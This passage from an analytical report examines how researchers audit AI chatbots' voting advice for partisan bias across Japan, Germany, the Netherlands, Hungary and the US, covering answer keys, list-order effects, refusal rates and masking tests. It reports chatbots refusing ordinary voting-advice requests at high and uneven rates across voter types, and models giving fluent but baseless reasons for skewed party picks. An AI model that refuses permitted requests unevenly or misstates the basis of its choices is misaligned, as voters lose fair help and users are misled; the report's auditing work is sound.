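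The two versions of Grok differ only in their access to X, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence that search has some effect. Over all prompts, access to X made little difference. The Communists' share fell by 1.0 point and the LDP's by 1.4, while Reiwa's rose by 1.9. The effect was much larger on single issues. Access to X reduced the Communists' share from 92 to 67 per cent among opponents of nuclear power, and raised it from 30 to 46 per cent among voters who wanted married couples to be able to keep separate surnames. Sources can thus change which of several tied parties a chatbot picks, but adding more sources does not reliably produce an even split.

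### List order and the habit of choosing one

All the prompts listed the parties in the same order, with the LDP first, the Communists fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth. A chatbot that stopped at the first party matching the voter would always recommend the Communists to someone who opposes constitutional amendment and the LDP to someone who supports it.

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that the order of the candidate items in a prompt can disproportionately influence which ones a language model recommends. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly chose options near the beginning as the list grew longer, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Those lists had as many as 160 options, so the effect may be weaker with eleven parties.

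The order of the list alone can't explain the Japanese results, however. Centrist Reform and Ishin were second and third in the list and both wanted to ban corporate donations, but four of the five systems recommended the Communists to at least 90 per cent of the voters who wanted this. The Communists were also the first party in the list that wanted to cut the consumption tax permanently or abolish it, yet the systems recommended them to at most 7 per cent of the voters who wanted the tax on food removed. Order could still decide closer cases. Miyazaki and Hall shuffled the web addresses in their labelling test for this reason, and it would be easy to shuffle the parties too.

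A chatbot might also settle on one party because models are bad at choosing evenly. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to choose at random among equivalent options often concentrate on a few of them. Stronger models could be worse at this, and they often gave fluent reasons for choices that had no logical basis. This would explain why Grok names one party 98 per cent of the time when three fit equally well, and why the LDP benefits in the same way on the right, but not why models from several companies settle on the same party. Something they share must point them to the Communists, possibly the party's prominence in training text, the order of the list or the party's website.

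An auditor could distinguish these possibilities much as in the German case, by giving the chatbot the Yomiuri answers with the party names replaced by letters and the list shuffled. If the chatbot still picks a single letter whatever the order, it has trouble with ties in general.

### Better sources and better advice

*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026), a commentary on the experiment, separates the informational problem of giving models a balanced set of sources from the advisory problem of deciding how a chatbot should turn a voter's values into a recommendation.

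To address the informational problem, Hall proposes that election commissions or non-partisan organisations publish party positions in a standard, machine-readable format that every AI system can query on equal terms. The proposal is modelled on the European VAA. Hall also wants news organisations to negotiate access with AI companies, for example through licences, instead of withdrawing altogether. Without such measures, Hall expects parties to write their websites for chatbots, much as they once learned to campaign on television. The Communists' rivals could try this, but the AI's recommendation would then depend on which party had the best web team.

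A neutral database would probably have prevented several of the errors in Japan. A chatbot that consulted the Yomiuri answers would have had no reason to recommend the Communists or the LDP to supporters of closer ties with China. The database would not resolve the tie over the constitution, because it would show that three parties gave the same answer. How a chatbot should handle that tie is part of the advisory problem.

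Hall's principles for an AI adviser only partly address this problem. They say the adviser should rely only on the values the voter declares, check parties' claims against their records, separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and admit what it doesn't know. Checking records could legitimately break a tie, for example if one of the three parties had voted against its stated position. But it also gives the chatbot more room for judgement when the voter's own views no longer distinguish the parties, and a vague impression that the Communists are the most serious opponents of amendment could be mistaken for an evaluation.

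It would be safer to tell the voter about the tie. A chatbot asked about the constitution could name the Communists, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, say that all three oppose amendment, and ask for the voter's views on China and foreign workers. If the voter has no opinion on either, the three parties remain equally good answers, and the chatbot should list them in random order. Miyazaki and Hall ruled this out by asking for one party on the first line, so their experiment can't show whether the chatbots would otherwise have mentioned the other two.

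## What the cases together require of a claim of bias

Every test of chatbots in Europe and Asia found something wrong, but the tests support very different claims. Liberties' preliminary Hungarian report, *Testing Political Advice in General-Purpose AI Systems* (2026), found that ChatGPT failed to recognise Tisza, based on one set of views repeated ten times. The German result for Gemini is based on about 6,000 voters but only one expert survey. The table gives the strongest claim each test can support.

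| Test | Answer key | Profiles | Parties | What it scored | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Saproza, Germany | Expert survey, three issues | 6,022 survey respondents | 7 | Party named | By this key, Gemini named the AfD too often (29% of voters, not 19%) |
| Dormuth and colleagues, Germany | Parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers | None | 5 | Stated party positions | Wahl.Chat departed from the parties' answers in 25% of cases |
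| Attia and Chudziak, Japan and South Korea | Coded manifestos | None | 4 per country | Order and level of emphasis | Models ordered parties better than they placed them |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Netherlands | StemWijzer and Kieskompas | 1,500, built to fit parties | 15 | Party ranked first | Two parties came first far too often, if the profiles were spread evenly |
| University of Copenhagen, Denmark | Candidates' questionnaire answers | Real candidates' answers | At least 8 | Party named | Some models never put certain established parties first |
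| Liberties, Hungary | Voksmonitor positions | One exact copy per party | 5 | Party named, match percentages | Both chatbots mostly failed to recognise an exact copy of Tisza's views |
| Miyazaki and Hall, Japan | Parties' answers to a newspaper | 24 single opinions | 11 | Party named | Chatbots gave most ties to one party on each side |

A claim that advice is biased requires recommendations for many different voters and an estimate of how many of those recommendations each party should have received. The tests of Wahl.Chat and of manifesto knowledge did not include voters, so they can reveal false information but not biased advice. The German test of Gemini comes closest to meeting both requirements.

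Ranking chatbots by these percentages would be a mistake because they measure different things. Wahl.Chat's 25 per cent is the share of its statements about parties that were wrong, while Gemini's 32 per cent is the share of voters for whom it recommended a different party from the key's. Scores also depend on the number of parties, since a random choice is right half the time with two parties, 14 per cent of the time with seven and 7 per cent with 15. Attia and Chudziak's baselines showed that a fixed answer can do much better than a random one. If the key names one party for 40 per cent of the voters, a chatbot that recommends that party to everybody scores 40 per cent. An auditor should report the fixed answer's score next to the chatbot's.

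### One scale for two parties

American audits can use a simpler measure because nearly every race is between a Democrat and a Republican. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the final days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent questions through the users' own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. One question asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race, given that the user cared most about the cost of living. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which memory setting had produced it.

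The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations (a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale). These figures are preliminary, and a few large changes could produce an average this small. A Democrat who asked about the Michigan race got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on. If one answer in forty moved by three points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be 0.075 points.

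The audit had no answer key, so it can't show whether memory made the answers better or worse. If ChatGPT remembered a user saying weeks earlier that rich people should pay more tax, it would have a good reason to lean towards the Democrat. But if it only guessed the user's party and told them what they wanted to hear, the answer would not follow from their stated views, even though the movement on the scale would be the same.

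*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that American chatbots do name candidates in other tests. The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the design studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

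The prompt said nothing about the voter, so there was no right candidate to name. Both models would count as heavily skewed, in opposite directions, under a rule that such cases should split evenly. The skew shows which way each model leans by default, which matters to anyone who asks for a name without giving any views. It is weak evidence about the advice voters would get after describing their views.

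The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* tested that situation with 12 models and six voters. One voter was "socially and economically liberal", and another usually but not always agreed with Republicans. The models could answer "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you". They refused in 740 of 1,440 responses, and all 700 of their recommendations matched the side the voter had described. An earlier version of Grok made 112 of those recommendations.

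The score was perfect largely because the question was easy. Someone who agrees with Democrats on the issues has nearly named the party already, and there is only one other. A Dutch voter who says only that they are left-wing could fit GroenLinks-PvdA, the Socialist Party or the Party for the Animals. The project also changed its answer key. Its design listed refusal as the right response to voters who agreed with a party but disliked its methods, but its final count treats the 69 recommendations to these voters as correct. Under the original key, the score would be 631 out of 700.

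Accuracy scores also don't show whether a model refuses some voters more often than others. Gemini 3 Flash named the Democrats ten times and the Republicans never, although the six voters came in mirrored pairs. All ten recommendations were correct, but only voters on one side received any. The project ran each prompt ten times, so all ten could come from a single prompt, and this isn't yet a finding about Gemini. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 21.1 per cent of the voters with right-leaning opinions and 16.4 per cent of those with left-leaning ones, and the rate reached 37.9 per cent for the right-leaning opinion on foreign workers. An auditor should therefore report refusals by type of voter alongside accuracy. Refusals also depend heavily on the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash refused 92 per cent of the time when the project offered refusal as an option, but Atkinson and Saproza got it to fill in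 a party for thousands of Germans.

A single scale works for two parties because every recommendation that one loses goes to the other. With four parties, it can miss a large bias. Suppose two left-wing parties count as −2 and two right-wing parties count as +2, and the key gives each party 25 per cent of the recommendations. A chatbot gives 50 per cent to one left-wing party, 50 per cent to one right-wing party, and none to the other two. The average rating is zero for both the key and the chatbot. In Japan, Grok's preference for the Communists over Reiwa and the Social Democrats would barely show on such a scale, because all three parties are on the left.

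Parties that are left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, such as Germany's BSW, cause a different problem. Such a party might score −3 on economics and +3 on culture, which averages to 0, the same as a centrist party that scores 0 on both. A voter who agrees completely with the first party is 3 + 3 = 6 points from the centrist party by city-block distance. Yet if a chatbot sent all such voters to the centrist party, the average rating of its advice would still be 0.

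Even in the United States, a single dimension does not capture all of a model's political leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with members of Congress and found them moderate on the main partisan dimension. On a second dimension, usually taken to reflect civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of Democratic legislators.

An auditor in a multiparty system should list every party's share of the recommendations beside its share under the key. One number can still summarise the list:

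M = ½ · Σ |rⱼ − kⱼ|

Here rⱼ is party j's share of the chatbot's recommendations and kⱼ is its share under the key. In the example with four parties, M is half of 25 + 25 + 25 + 25, or 50 per cent, so the chatbot must have given at least half the voters a different party from the key's. The true figure may be higher, because if the chatbot wrongly swaps equal numbers of voters between two parties, both shares stay the same. M also doesn't show which parties gained or lost share, so it can't replace the list.

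To assess a model's own leaning, we can similarly ask which parties it is closest to. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) does this for the Swedish election of September 2026, where a label such as "left-leaning" would not identify which of several parties the model resembled.

### What several keys allow an auditor to say

Competent researchers can build different keys for the same election, which limits what disagreement with any one key can prove. Gatti's correlations don't show how often two keys would name different parties for the same voter, so the numbers in the following examples are invented.

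Suppose an expert key and a VAA key name the same party for 75 per cent of voters, and a chatbot matches the expert key for 70 per cent. If an auditor marked the VAA key against the expert key, it would score only 75 per cent. The chatbot is therefore only 5 points below a method that many political scientists would accept, and its 30 per cent disagreement with the expert key can't simply be read as how often it is wrong.

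How much of its advice is bad depends on which voters it got wrong, so this doesn't mean that only 5 per cent is bad. The table shows two chatbots that each match the expert key for 70 out of 100 voters.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the party both keys agree on (75 voters) | 70 | 45 |
| Names the expert key's party where the keys differ (25 voters) | 0 | 25 |
| Names the VAA key's party where the keys differ (25 voters) | 25 | 0 |
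| Matches the expert key | 70 | 70 |
| Matches the VAA key | 95 | 45 |
| Matches neither key | 5 | 30 |

Chatbots A and B have the same score against the expert key, but A's recommendations are nearly always defensible, while B recommends a party that neither key supports to 30 voters. An auditor who publishes only that score leaves out how often neither key supports the recommendation, which is what the reader most needs to know. The German study of Gemini leaves this out because it used only one key.

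The same reasoning applies to a party's share. Suppose a party gets 29 per cent of a chatbot's recommendations, while an expert key implies 19 per cent and a VAA key implies 27. The excess is between 2 and 10 points. The auditor can say that the chatbot favoured the party by both keys, and that the size of the advantage depends on the key. If a third key, built from manifestos, implies 31 per cent, the party's share is 2 points too low by that key, and the auditor can no longer say whether the chatbot favoured the party or disadvantaged it.

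Averaging the keys would hide their disagreement about the direction of the bias. The mean of 19, 27 and 31 is about 26, so the chatbot would appear to have an excess of 3 points, even though one key shows a shortfall. The keys may also share a mistake that puts the true figure outside their range, so the range isn't a margin of error.

Small gaps also need a check for chance. The chatbot and the key advise the same people, so the gap depends only on voters for whom just one of them names the party. With 500 voters, an excess of 2 points could mean that the chatbot alone named the party for 30 voters and the key alone for 20. If each of these 50 voters were equally likely to be in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20 per cent of the time. With 6,000 voters, the same percentages give 360 against 240, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

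It also helps to look separately at the voters on whom all the keys agree. If the chatbot also recommends the party to too many of them, disagreement between the keys can't explain the excess. These voters are probably easier to match because their views clearly fit one party, so the error rate among them is likely to understate the rate for other voters.

Some findings hardly depend on the choice of answer key, such as the Dutch chatbots' failure to match exact copies of the CDA's answers to the party. If StemWijzer had recorded the party's position wrongly, the copied profile would have contained the same error, so the two would still have matched.

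### Could a developer always find an excuse?

If every reasonable key counts, a developer accused of bias might search until it finds one that makes its chatbot look unbiased. Three sources of party positions, three matching rules and two ways of weighting issues make 18 keys, and at least one would very likely come close to the chatbot's results. An auditor could just as easily search for the key that makes the chatbot look worst.

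The remedy for both problems is to settle on the keys before running the chatbot and report the results for all of them. The auditor should publish the sources, the matching rules, the weights and the rule for ties. The auditor can still leave out a source for a reason given in advance. For example, Gatti's results would justify leaving out Euromanifestos for redistribution, but not after the auditor has seen which party they favour.

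A report on all 18 keys is more useful if it shows which choice changes the result than if it counts how many keys give the same answer. If twelve of the keys use expert placements in some form, a majority of twelve to six may only reflect an error those twelve share. A reader who sees that the party's excess disappears under every key with directional matching, and under no other, can judge whether directional matching suits the question the voters asked.

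A developer that uses a key to justify one party's share also has to accept the shares it implies for the other parties. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so a key that implies 31 per cent for one party leaves less for the others. If that key gives a neighbouring party 15 per cent and the chatbot gave it 25, the developer has justified the first party's share but still has to explain the neighbour's extra 10 points. In the German case, the directional rule might justify the extra AfD recommendations but not the shortage for Die Linke.

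A developer also should not switch keys from voter to voter. The invented party from earlier has 19 per cent under the expert key and 27 per cent under the VAA key. If both keys name it for the same 14 per cent of voters, then 19 + 27 − 14 = 32 per cent of voters are matched to it by one key or both. A chatbot could recommend the party to 29 per cent of voters and have a key to support each recommendation, even though neither key names it for more than 27 per cent. Each recommendation would be defensible, but the chatbot would have chosen the party too often where the keys disagreed.

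A developer's best defence against a claim of bias is to publish in advance the positions, weights and rule that its chatbot is supposed to use. Anyone could then check whether the advice follows from them, as critics already do with voting advice applications (VAAs). The positions might still be wrong, but people could dispute them directly.

### Tests that need no key

An auditor can find some faults without deciding which party is right, by changing something that should make no difference to the advice and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the chatbot has a problem, but a chatbot that passes may still give bad advice, because these tests don't measure whether the party fits the voter.

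Repeating the same prompt is the simplest test, and the others depend on it. In *JEV versus LLMs*, a model that judged pairs of political statements picked the same winner in 98.6 per cent of 493 repeated requests. Suppose reversing the list of parties changes 20 per cent of a chatbot's recommendations, but asking again with the same list changes 15 per cent, as it did with Gemini in Germany. Then only about 5 percentage points can be attributed to the order. The Princeton researchers likewise asked every question twice under each memory setting to see how much the answers varied when the setting stayed the same.

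Repetition is necessary even with the model's randomness setting turned down. The AI Voting Advice Project set it to zero and still sometimes got different answers to identical prompts. AI judges also vary. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, had three judge models rate the impartiality of the same answers three times, and the ratings differed on 1.3 to 9.2 per cent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

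Repeating a test reveals random error but not stable bias. A chatbot that recommends one party to everybody would pass perfectly because its answer never changes. In Japan, the differences between the models' recommendations stayed much the same over seven days, which rules out a temporary glitch but does not show which model was right. Some variation is desirable when several parties fit a voter equally well.

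Changing the order of the parties shows whether their place in the list affects the advice. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* changed its choice in nearly 9 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the two statements, compared with 1.4 per cent when they repeated the question without swapping them. In one of two studies, the model had almost no average preference for either position, but 8.5 per cent of its choices still flipped. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so an auditor has to count the changed answers.

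Eleven Japanese parties can be listed in nearly 40 million orders, but eleven lists are enough to put every party in every position once. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this kind of rotation, known as a Latin square, to test 17 models on questions with ten options. The models still showed a slight preference for the top of the list. One option got 15.6 per cent of its selections when it was listed first, where 10 per cent would be even. Rotation evens out this advantage across the options in the totals, but a voter who sends one list still gets an answer affected by its order. Testing by rotation also doesn't apply to a voter who names no parties, because the chatbot then makes up its own list.

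Researchers can test whether people with the same views get the same advice by adding irrelevant facts about the voter. Miyazaki and Hall found that a voter's gender affected how often the chatbots recommended the LDP, but whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside mostly made no significant difference. A model might have learned that women vote for the LDP less often and used this to guess opinions the voter hadn't stated.

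The auditor has to be sure that the fact is irrelevant. A voter's region matters if some parties aren't on the ballot there, and a voter's age might be a fair clue to which pension policy they mean. This test also can't detect a bias that applies to everyone, such as the chatbots' preference for the Communists among left-wing parties, which affected men and women alike.

Masking party names tests whether a party's name affects the advice independently of its policies. The auditor gives the chatbot every party's positions twice, once with the real names and once with labels such as "Party A", and compares the recommendations for the same voters. The positions needn't be accurate, or even real, because they are the same both times. But because the auditor supplies them, the test can't detect whether the chatbot would get the parties' positions wrong on its own, which may well be the most common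 fault.

Peters and colleagues tested the effect of hiding party names on a related task. They gave three models German and Dutch parties' explanations of their positions, taken from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, and asked where each party stood. In Germany, the models tended to tone down strong political language, most of all the AfD's, and GPT-5.4 did this less when the names were hidden. Most other effects were small when the explanations were clear. When the researchers made the explanations vague, hiding the names helped slightly for most parties but made two models' answers about BSW clearly worse. The names therefore influenced the models, but did not simply favour one side.

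Masking a party's name may not hide the party if its policies identify it. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) masks posts by Spanish party leaders but leaves many other politicians' names in place, because removing them would empty many posts. Even the placeholder for a political actor almost always stands for Pedro Sánchez in his two rivals' posts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) masks the names of countries in political conflicts, then checks the masking by asking the models to guess the hidden names from a list. An auditor could do the same with parties and report the results separately for those the chatbot recognised.

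The labels themselves can affect the results. In *Poli-Bias*, one of the AI judges tended to prefer one of the two placeholders whatever it stood for. *Poli-Bias* also masked invented countries, which have no real identity to hide, to measure how much the new wording alone changed the scores. For one judge, masking lowered the scores by 0.25 points for real countries and 0.05 for invented ones, so identity accounted for about 0.20 points on a scale from 0 to 15. With parties, an auditor could shuffle the letters between runs and add a few invented parties for the same purpose.

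*Poli-Bias* can't determine whether a change after masking reflects a model's prior views about a country or the loss of legitimate knowledge, and party names raise the same question. A chatbot may avoid recommending a party because it has absorbed hostile coverage, or because it has information that the party voted against the policy it now promises. Neither should affect the answer if the voter asked only for the closest match on policy. But if the voter also asked which party would keep its word, the name is part of the evidence, and hiding it would make the advice worse.
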